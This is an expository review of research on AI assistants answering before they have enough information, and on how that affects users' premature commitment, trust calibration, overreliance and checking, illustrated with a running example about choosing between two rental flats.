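# Premature answering and trust calibration in AI assistants

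## What trust calibration and premature commitment mean

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude usually starts to answer within seconds, even if the request lacks information needed for a good answer. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study how this affects when readers make up their minds, whether they trust the assistant about as much as it deserves, and how much they check. Much of their vocabulary comes from older work on autopilots and industrial control systems.

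An everyday exchange is enough to introduce the terms. A user describes two flats and asks an assistant which one to rent. The flat on Mill Road costs £1,400 a month and is ten minutes from the user's office. The flat on Park Street costs £1,050 and is forty minutes away. The user forgets to mention that they cannot spend more than £1,100. The assistant could respond in at least six ways:

- answer at once, for example "Take Mill Road, it saves you an hour of travel a day"
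- give the same answer after a pause
- have the user pick a flat first, and only then show its own pick
- ask what the user can afford, which is a clarifying question
- give a qualified answer, such as Mill Road if the rent is within reach and Park Street if not
- decline to choose, on the ground that it does not know enough

The immediate recommendation of Mill Road is a premature answer, meaning one that the assistant gives before it has the information it needs to answer well. An assistant that waits ten seconds and then recommends Mill Road still has no information about the budget, so the pause can only help through what the user does with it.

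### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, human or machine, expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) calls this the most common definition in research on trust in AI. Reliance is a behaviour, meaning whether the user accepts, changes or rejects the advice. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, and reliance by watching, for instance, whether people switch their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a study that records only the switching has not measured trust.

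Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance." In the example of the flats, one user doubts the assistant's judgment but relies on it and takes Mill Road because they have to reply to the landlord by noon. Another trusts the assistant but rejects its advice because their partner strongly prefers Park Street. According to Lee and See, lack of time, workload and confidence in one's own ability can all cause trust and reliance to differ. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds the wish to avoid risk and the wish to explore what a system can do. A design can therefore change reliance without changing trust, or the reverse.

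### Trust calibration

Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the assistant's actual accuracy. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability. Trust equals capability along the diagonal. Points above it represent overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, and points below it represent distrust, where trust falls short.

They add two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust separates more capable systems from less capable ones. With poor resolution, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time about what a lease says and 65% of the time about which flat will suit someone. A user who trusts it at 80% for everything matches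 the average of the two, but doubts the lease summary too much and the recommendation too little.

The momentary kind of specificity matters most for premature answers. The same assistant, asked the same question, is more likely to be right once it has the user's budget, so well-calibrated trust would rise when the user supplies it. But a fluent recommendation can look much the same with or without the budget, and the user may have no way to tell how much to trust it. Questions, qualifications and refusals could all signal to the user that this particular answer is based on less information. A pause could too, but only if the assistant pauses more when it has less information.

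### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a research synthesis from Microsoft, sets out these and the other two cases in a two-by-two table. Designers want the other two, in which users accept right advice and reject wrong advice. If the budget rules out Mill Road, a user who signs for it on the assistant's word is overrelying. If the assistant had recommended Park Street and the user had ignored the advice and signed for Mill Road, the user would have been underrelying.

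A design can reduce overreliance by improving discrimination, the user's ability to tell right advice from wrong, or by raising the acceptance threshold, so that users reject more advice, whether right or wrong. Only better discrimination helps users both accept less wrong advice and reject less right advice. Counting only the wrong answers users accept doesn't show which of the two changed, because either change lowers that count.

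Another weakness of the definition is that it judges people's reliance by results. Passi and colleagues describe a task on which people are right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is sensible there, but under the definition, anyone who follows it on the rare occasion when it errs is overrelying. Biswas (2026) makes the same point with a mathematical model in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. For example, an assistant's answers might be right with probability 0.8, half right with probability 0.1 and wrong with probability 0.1, and a user who knows these figures exactly might do best by accepting answers without checking them. If a half-right answer counts as half an error, that user's expected overreliance is 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. The ideal level of overreliance is therefore generally not zero, and some of what experiments count as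 error results from a reasonable policy.

Real questions about flats also have no single correct answer, because two people with the same budget may value an hour's commute differently. Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance is harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgments, where no clear benchmark exists. Experimenters therefore have good reason to prefer puzzles and factual questions, but the results may not carry over to the choices people care about most.

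### Premature commitment

Premature commitment occurs when a user settles on a conclusion before the evidence available to them warrants it. For example, a user commits prematurely if they read an assistant's answer, "Take Mill Road", and write to the landlord without checking the rent against a budget they already know.

Premature commitment differs from overreliance in two respects. People can commit too early to a conclusion that turns out to be right, and the conclusion can be their own hunch rather than the assistant's. To measure premature commitment, an experimenter therefore needs to know when people made up their minds and what they had seen by then, as well as whether the final answer was correct.

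The nearest established idea in psychology is the need for closure, which Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, define as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. It varies from person to person, and situations can also provoke it. They derive two tendencies from it. Urgency, or "seizing", is the inclination to reach closure as soon as possible, and permanence, or "freezing", is the inclination to keep it for as long as possible. An instant recommendation suits both, because it gives the user something definite to seize on, and the budget, if it comes to mind later, is then an unwelcome reason to reopen the question. The theory is less clear about delay, since someone who badly wants an answer may seize on their own first guess during a wait instead of keeping an open mind.

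### Why delay might help

Anchoring is a more specific reason to worry about the first answer a user sees. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, observed that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. They typically adjust too little, so the final estimate stays biased towards the starting point. In the flats example, "Mill Road" would be the starting point, and the later thought that £1,400 is a lot of money would move the user less than it should. Tversky and Kahneman wrote about numbers and probabilities, so applying their finding to a verbal recommendation needs separate evidence.

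Anchoring should depend more on the order in which the user encounters answers than on how long they wait. If the user looks at a blank screen for ten seconds, the assistant's answer is still the first one they see. Asking the user to decide first changes the order, but they may then anchor on their own guess and adjust too little towards good advice. Tversky and Kahneman held that a starting point can also come from a person's own incomplete calculation. On this account, deciding first should reduce overreliance but could increase underreliance.

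Designers of delays most readily cite dual-process theory. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a version in which fast, automatic processes produce a default response, and slower reflection may or may not step in to change it. Reflection makes heavy demands on working memory and lets a person think through hypothetical cases. Popular accounts call the two kinds of thinking System 1 and System 2, but Evans and Stanovich have dropped these labels because they suggest that each kind is a single system in the brain. Designers hope that a wait, or a request to decide first, gives reflection a chance to intervene. Cognitive forcing means making users think about a problem before they can use the AI's advice. Friction is the broader term for any deliberate obstacle or delay meant to prompt thought.

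*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) describes one way this could happen, using a three-stage model by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues. First, intuition produces one or more quick responses. Next, the mind checks them for conflict. If it detects none, the person accepts the leading intuition with little scrutiny. If it detects a conflict, the person thinks harder, and may either set the first response aside to consider alternatives or merely build a case for it. Suppose the user has already picked Park Street when the assistant recommends Mill Road. The user can see the disagreement, which should prompt thought. A user who sees only the assistant's pick has no such disagreement to notice. But under the model, the first user may also think hard and become more attached to Park Street, so noticing the disagreement does not guarantee a better decision.

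Critics object that dual-process theories are vague, that the features they ascribe to each kind of thinking do not reliably occur together, and that a single process could explain the same data. Evans and Stanovich concede part of this. They call it a fallacy that bias always comes from intuition and correct answers always come from reflection, and they treat speed as a common correlate of intuition, not its definition. This matters for the design of assistants because a user given ten extra seconds may not spend them reflecting, and a user who does reflect may reject good advice.

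### When checking pays

Verification effort is the time a user spends and the actions they take to check an answer, such as rereading it or opening sources. It has at least two parts, which *Alignment Debt* (2025) measures separately: whether people check at all, and how many sources they consult when they do.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that failing to check an AI's answer is a strategic choice, though often not a conscious one, whereas accounts based on bias treat it as a lapse. People weigh the effort of doing the task themselves, or of verifying the answer, against the near-effortless option of accepting it. This would explain why few people answer an important email from their boss with a suggested automatic reply. On this view, a forced wait works because accepting the answer is no longer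 instant and thinking during the wait takes no additional time.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) states the trade-off as a formula, for people who review data that software has read from documents. Let q be the probability that an answer is right, L the loss if the user acts on a wrong one, c the cost of checking, and r the probability that the answer is still wrong after the check. Accepting at once has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Checking has an expected loss of c + rL. Checking is better when

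c + rL < (1 − q)L.

If a check catches a share k of the errors and introduces no new ones, then r = (1 − k)(1 − q), and the condition reduces to

(1 − q) × k × L > c.

In words, checking pays when the chance of an error, times the chance of catching it, times its cost exceeds the cost of checking.

Suppose an assistant recommends a flat, and the recommendation has a 20% chance of being wrong. Spending half an hour with the listings and a bank statement would catch three in four errors, and the user values that time at £20. Getting out of the wrong lease costs £1,000. The expected saving from checking is 0.20 × 0.75 × £1,000 = £150, which is more than £20, so the user should check. The break-even point is an error rate of about 2.7%, below which the user does better to accept the answer without checking.

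Some users describe a rough version of this rule. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people deal with false statements by language models, 38% of participants said they always verify what they receive and 51% said they do so selectively. A quarter said they decide based on the likely consequences of an error. These figures are self-reported, and participants may be less diligent in practice.

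The formula doesn't account for what users learn from checking. In Biswas's model, users learn an assistant's true quality only when they verify its answers; unchecked use gives them a noisier and more favorable impression. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. As errors become rare, checking matters less for catching them and more for keeping users' trust accurate. A check that seems wasteful for one answer may therefore be worthwhile because it helps the user judge how far to trust later ones.

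### Why delay might backfire

Delay may also increase trust without improving accuracy. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports that people can prefer a website that makes them wait while it displays its effort to one that responds instantly, even when the results are identical. Earlier work had proposed that people use effort as a shortcut for judging quality. If so, a user who watches an assistant "think" for twenty seconds about Mill Road may believe the recommendation was carefully considered, even though the assistant still has no budget to work from. A neatly qualified answer could gain undeserved trust in the same way.

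A pause before an answer might look like care to one user and incompetence to another. Cho and Schwarz (2008) argue in *Of great art and untalented artists* that what people conclude from effort depends on the theory they have in mind, for instance whether good art takes work or talent. Passi and colleagues warn that users often treat an answer's speed, fluency and length as signs of accuracy.

The cost-benefit rule shows how misplaced credit would do harm. Users act on the error rate they perceive, not the real one. If a thoughtful-looking pause lowers a user's estimate of the error rate from 20% to 2%, the expected saving from a check appears to drop from £150 to £15, below the check's £20 cost. The user then skips the check, even though the real error rate is still 20%.

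## Why language models answer before they know enough

Many requests to chatbots lack important details. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to label 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 23% were hard to answer well because they left something out. One person asked for places to park near 72nd Street, and another asked why a friend barely talked to them any more. Given requests like these, GPT-4 usually answered directly and much less often asked a short question.

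### How often newer models do the same

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) ran five models on four medical tests between November 2025 and April 2026. Premature closure is the medical term for settling on a diagnosis or plan too soon.

Two of the tests, MedQA and AfriMed-QA, consist of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers removed the correct option from half of the questions and let the models decline to answer, so choosing any option on those questions counted as a failure. The third test used 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. Failures there included answering a vague question without asking for details, and giving advice about a possible emergency without telling the patient to get care. The fourth used 191 requests that doctors wrote to provoke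 unsafe answers.

Each model took every test twice, the second time with an added safety instruction. On the exam questions, the instruction was to abstain unless highly confident. On the other two tests, it was to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to state uncertainty instead of speculating. The table gives failure rates in percent, first without the instruction and then with it.

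| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
| AfriMed-QA | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
| HealthBench | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
| Provocations | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

The models' ranking changes from test to test. Claude Opus 4.7 failed most often on the exam questions and least often on the provocations, so a single score for answering too early would be misleading. The exam results are also the least relevant to premature answering, because those questions describe the patient fully and leave out only the correct answer choice.

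The closest match to everyday requests, such as help choosing a flat to rent, is a group of 181 HealthBench questions that lacked context but showed no sign of danger. Without the safety instruction, models failed on between 73% (GPT-5.4) and 96% (DeepSeek R1) of these questions, but on only 5% to 36% of vague questions about possible emergencies. The models seem to react more to signs of danger than to missing information, and everyday requests contain few such signs.

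The safety instruction lowered every model's failure rate on every test. Four of the models lost only one percentage point of accuracy, on average, on intact exam questions. Grok 3 improved most on the exams but lost more accuracy than those four. Some premature answering is therefore default behavior that a sentence or two of instruction can change, though most of it remained.

The standard prompt in the last two tests included an instruction to give "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which discourages questions and may have raised the failure rates. GPT-5.4 judged all the replies, including its own, which could also have affected the rates. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well (a kappa of 0.685, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

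### What an early answer costs later

A premature answer might do little harm if the assistant corrected it as soon as the user supplied the missing details. Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete requests into pieces. One was a school maths problem about how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds his speed, the target and the melting in later messages, at most one per turn. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, so it could respond if the assistant asked a question. The assistant's instructions did not mention that details were missing.

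The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models:

- from OpenAI, GPT-4o-mini (July 2024 version), GPT-4o (November 2024), GPT-4.1 and o3 (both April 2025)
- from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025)
- from Google, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025)
- from Cohere, Command A (March 2025)
- six open models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 2 13B and Phi-4

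Models scored 39% lower on average when they received a request piece by piece than when they received it all at once. Rewording explains little of the drop, because the models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces together in a bulleted list. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before replying, did about as badly as the others.

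Laban and Hayashi then sorted the conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. They could do this only for coding and maths. In the other four tasks, models mostly attempted an answer in the first turn, which left too little variation to study.

| When the first full answer came | Average score (out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| First 20% of the conversation | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
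| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher in the last group than in the first, but not every score rose steadily. DeepSeek-R1's score, for example, dropped from 66.4 in the fourth group to 50.2 in the last.

The scoring did not penalise early attempts. A model could try again after each new piece of information, and a correct answer at any point counted as a success, so models that answered early had, if anything, more tries. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a model that answers early fills the gaps with assumptions, which persist in its later attempts and conflict with what the user says next. For example, an assistant that recommends Mill Road has in effect assumed that the user can pay £1,400. If the user then gives a limit of £1,100, the assistant might suggest finding a flatmate for Mill Road when it should switch to Park Street.

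Two other results fit this explanation. Answers got longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than those the models wrote from complete requests, as if the models had patched old code instead of starting again. When the user restated everything in one final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it got the same pieces at the start of a fresh conversation. Something in the earlier exchange lowered its score, although this doesn't prove that it was the early answers.

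The comparison by timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment didn't control when the models answered, so early answers may have come on different kinds of problem from late ones. The sorting may also have favoured late answers. Each conversation ended at the first correct answer, so if the researchers measured timing against the conversation's actual length, a correct first attempt always fell in the last group, however early it came. A better test would control when the models can answer.

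### Making models wait

In April 2026, Fang, Chen and colleagues split 1,035 medical cases into pieces and presented each case in two ways (*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, 2026). In one, the model received the diagnostic question and answer options first, with an instruction to wait until it had enough information. In the other, it received the question only at the end. Both versions used the same pieces in the same order.

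They tested 11 models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026); GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20B (all 2025); the small open models Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2-7B; and four models adapted for medicine, Med42-v2 (2024) in two sizes, MedGemma-27B and MedGemma-1.5-4B. The table shows how often three of them were right on the 600 MedQA cases.

| Model | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
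| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the three models at waiting, but when it saw the question first, it never gave a final answer in 22% of cases. Despite the instruction to wait, Med42-v2-70B answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and options, with no information about the patient.

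GPT-5-mini often answered too early but recovered. It changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%, and it ended up almost exactly as accurate as when the question came last. For this model, answering early would mainly harm a user who acted on the first answer without reading further. Med42-v2-70B recovered only partly.

This is more encouraging than what Laban and Hayashi found, and the tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model can easily swap one listed diagnosis for another, but a program written on a wrong assumption stays in the conversation as material to edit, and Laban and Hayashi expected tasks that involve editing to suffer more. Some of the models are also newer.

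Certain information, such as laboratory results, can prompt a model to answer before it knows enough. Fang and colleagues took 249 cases that included laboratory results and moved the results to different points. When the results came at the second of ten turns, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that turn in 75% of cases. This fell to 14% when they came at the fifth turn and 8% at the tenth, partly because the model had often answered already by the later turns. Still, the results often prompted an immediate answer when the model had seen almost nothing else.

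*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on logic puzzles with missing facts, which the models could request one at a time, and did not accept early answers. In a preliminary test, models from the GPT-5, gpt-oss, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families called an incomplete puzzle complete only 0.6% of the time, but they underestimated how much was missing. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high.

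The main intervention used puzzles that lacked three facts. If a model tried to answer before asking three questions, the researchers rejected the answer and told it to ask another question. After three questions, it could stop at any point, even if it hadn't asked the right ones. The researchers then measured how often the facts it had gathered were enough to solve the puzzle.

| Model (all from 2025) | Free to answer | Early answers rejected |
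| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 27.5% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B, high reasoning effort | 81.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 88.7% |

Only the two Qwen models improved by a statistically significant amount. The other two already took more than five turns on average, so the rule rarely affected them. Even with the rule, the larger Qwen model gathered enough facts in only about half the puzzles, yet it solved 98% of them when the researchers supplied the missing facts. It struggled both because it stopped too soon and because it did not know what to ask. Huang and colleagues also note that the rule reveals how many facts are missing, which an assistant talking to a real user would not know.

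The newest models in these four studies were available by April 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

### Why training favours an immediate answer

Developers commonly fine-tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of reply they prefer. Herlihy and colleagues argue that this encourages premature answers because the raters usually judge one reply at a time.

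A rater might compare two possible replies to the request about the two flats. "Take Mill Road, it saves you an hour of travel a day" looks helpful, and it doesn't look wrong because the rater doesn't know the user's budget either. The benefit of asking "How much can you afford?" would appear only in the next reply, which the rater never sees.

The argument can also be put in symbols. Let g be the user's goal, q the request and a₁ the first reply. Training of this kind maximises the expected value of

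U(g, q, a₁),

as the raters judge it. The user cares about the whole conversation,

U(g, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, …),

where o₁ is what the user says after the first reply and a₂ is the assistant's second reply. A good question improves a₂, which the first formula leaves out.

Benchmarks may also encourage premature answering. According to *No One Size Fits All* (2026), Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual training and evaluation methods reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. For example, if a four-option question gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

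Herlihy and colleagues offer their account as a conjecture. GPT-4's preference for direct answers fits it, but other causes could produce the same preference, such as training text in which answers usually follow questions. Testing the conjecture would require training two copies of a model, one on ratings of single replies and one on ratings of whole conversations, and comparing how often they ask clarifying questions. None of the studies above does this. The explanation would also apply less to a model whose developer already rates whole conversations.

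### When asking is worth it

A simple calculation shows when an assistant should ask. Say there is a 0.6 probability that the user can afford Mill Road and a 0.4 probability that they can't and need Park Street. A recommendation is worth 1 if it matches the user's situation and 0 if it doesn't. The best immediate answer is Mill Road, which is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

If the assistant asks about the budget first, it will always recommend the right flat, but the question costs the user some time and effort, c. Asking is then worth 1 − c, so it pays when

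1 − c > 0.6, or c < 0.4.

In general, if the most likely reading of a request has probability p, asking a question is better than answering immediately when c < 1 − p, where c is the burden the question places on the user. A rater who scored only the first reply would give the recommendation 0.6 on average and the question 0, and so would prefer the recommendation even if the question placed no burden on the user.

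The calculation assumes that the assistant knows the probabilities. If it wrongly puts the chance that Mill Road is affordable at 0.9, it will ask only when c is below 0.1. The puzzle results suggest that models tend to be overconfident in this way.

The calculation also assumes that asking always resolves the uncertainty. If the question works only with probability s, and the assistant otherwise falls back on Mill Road, asking has an expected value of 0.6 + 0.4s − c. It is then better than answering immediately only when c < 0.4s. If the question works half the time, c must be below 0.2.

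An assistant has more reason to ask first when a wrong answer would do more harm. If a wrong recommendation is worth −L to the user instead of 0, answering at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4L, and the limit on c rises to 0.4(1 + L). With L = 2, asking is better whenever c is below 1.2.

The assistant could also give a qualified answer that covers both cases. This is worth 1 − h, where h is the effort of reading it and picking the part that applies. It is better than asking whenever h is less than c, the burden of a question, which has to include any irritation it causes. With two flats and one unknown, h is small, but it grows quickly with more unknowns, which is why Herlihy and colleagues use the length of a reply as a rough measure of the effort it requires of the user.

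Finally, the calculation leaves out what the user does after getting an answer. Suppose they check the recommendation at a cost v, catch a wrong one with probability k, and then choose the other flat. Answering at once is now worth 0.6 + 0.4k − v, so asking pays only when

c < 0.4(1 − k) + v.

With k = 0.75 and v = 0.05, the limit falls from 0.4 to 0.15, so an assistant has less reason to ask when its users check carefully. But the reply may affect whether the user checks. If a confident recommendation persuades the user not to check, k and v both drop to zero and the limit returns to 0.4.

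## What an immediate answer does to users' commitment and trust

Saying "I don't know", which researchers call judgment suspension, is one of the simplest ways to avoid premature commitment. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people suspend judgment less often when an AI offers them an answer.

In five experiments, 3,132 people saw the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers, and its answers were almost always wrong.

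The experiment randomly assigned participants to have access to the AI or not, and everyone could decline to answer. Blank responses, "I don't know" and random typing counted as suspending judgment, while a tentative guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

In Study 1a, participants could send each question to the live model, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later studies used recorded answers. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They were shown this rule once in Study 2 and with every question in Studies 3 and 4. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to each question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results.

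| Study | Participants | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a (live AI, on request) | 314 | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (recorded, on request) | 310 | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (recorded, on request) | 812 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (recorded, on request) | 843 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
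| | | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (recorded, unasked) | 853 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every study, access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. In Study 3, with no money at stake, participants without the AI answered 68% of the questions and got 28% right, while participants with the AI answered 98% and got 11% right. If participants had used the AI's answers only in place of "I don't know", the share of right answers would have stayed at 28%, so some must have given the AI's wrong answer to questions they would otherwise have got right.

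Participants with the AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, people rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, the average rating was 29.6 without the AI, close to their actual accuracy, and 75.9 with it. These averages include questions that people declined to answer, but this explains little of the difference. Even if everyone who declined gave a rating of 0, the average rating for the remaining answers without the AI would be only about 36.

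### What money at stake changed

Under the payment rule, answering pays only when a person is more than 50% likely to be right. If p is that probability, the expected gain in cents is

10p − 10(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 0.5. Few people should have answered these questions, with or without the AI.

Money made participants somewhat more careful. In Study 3 they asked for the AI's answer to 4.53 of the six questions on average, down from 5.27. Those with access to the AI declined to answer more often and got more answers right, though the AI's effect on judgment suspension was about as large as before. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would raise suspension less when the AI was available, but none of the three studies supported this.

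In Study 3, the remaining overreliance on the AI cost participants money. Without the AI, those with money at stake got an average of 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, which works out at a loss of about 3 cents over six questions. With the AI, they got 16% right and 76% wrong, a loss of about 36 cents. The stake was only ten cents per question, though, and people might hold back more if an error could cost them a deposit on a flat.

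### What the film questions cannot show

Access to the AI was randomly assigned, so it caused the drop in judgment suspension. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the one about Monica's vehicle but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to assistants like these could reasonably expect a good answer about a film, so some of the overreliance may have come from trusting AI in a way that works well elsewhere.

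For the same reason, a drop in "I don't know" answers isn't harmful in itself. If the AI had usually been right, the same drop would have meant more correct answers. The researchers didn't test this and call it the main open question.

Low effort could also explain part of the drop. A participant who wants to finish quickly may leave the box blank when there is no AI and copy the AI's answer when there is one. Only the blank counts as judgment suspension, though neither response involves much thought about whether one knows enough. The study also didn't record whether people checked answers elsewhere or when they made up their minds, so it can't show how quickly they committed.

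Most importantly for assistant design, the experiments compared an answer with no answer, not an early answer with a late one or a plain answer with a qualified one. Study 1a used live replies, which can be slow when the model is under heavy load. Suspension was still only 6%, but the researchers did not vary the waiting time.

### When the AI is right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer and varied whether the AI was right. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

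Participants could consult GPT-4o within the survey as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Participants without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, even though they consulted it only about half the time. Their average confidence was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without the AI, and it did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

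These figures put the harm in proportion. If an AI is right with probability a, and people respond to it as they did here, access to it raises their accuracy when

71.0a + 31.5(1 − a) > 45.8,

or when a is above about 0.36. The AI in this experiment was right about half the time, so access to it helped slightly on average. The film questions were far below the break-even point.

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". In their second experiment (485 people), some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third (450 people), some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The table shows how often participants who consulted the AI gave its answer as their own.

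| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Reward and feedback led people to reject more wrong advice and accept slightly more right advice. People probably worked harder, too, since accuracy on a puzzle done without the AI was 64.2% with reward and feedback, compared with 42.4% when people got neither. Because the experiment always combined reward and feedback, it can't show which of them mattered.

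The time limit is the closest these experiments come to testing delay, though it reduces thinking time instead of adding it. It lowered accuracy on puzzles with AI access from 51.9% to 38.9%, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. It had no statistically reliable effect on how well people told right advice from wrong. But in an analysis of all three experiments, people who consulted the AI and got a wrong answer corrected it only 6.2% of the time under time pressure, against 19.7% overall. Too little time seems to make errors harder to catch. These results don't show whether extra time would help people who already have as much as they want.

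The rates of following wrong advice probably overstate surrender. The AI gave the wrong answer that many people reach unaided, so some participants who "followed" it were making the same mistake on their own. Others may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that wrong advice did harm.

Trust and reliance were correlated. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. However, participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the AI may have affected their scores.

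### Losing trust after confident errors

Participants in the film studies never learned that the AI was wrong, but real users sometimes do, and their trust might then better match the assistant's accuracy.

An early test found that confident errors can lower trust quickly and for a long time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw an invented question, the system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then found out whether they were correct.

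For one group, the system's stated confidence was a good guide throughout. Another group had ten normal rounds, then five in which the system was confidently wrong, then 45 more normal ones. The first group bet 7 cents on average and judged the system correctly 89% of the time, compared with 5 cents and 78% for the second. Rounds in which the system was right but unconfident damaged trust less.

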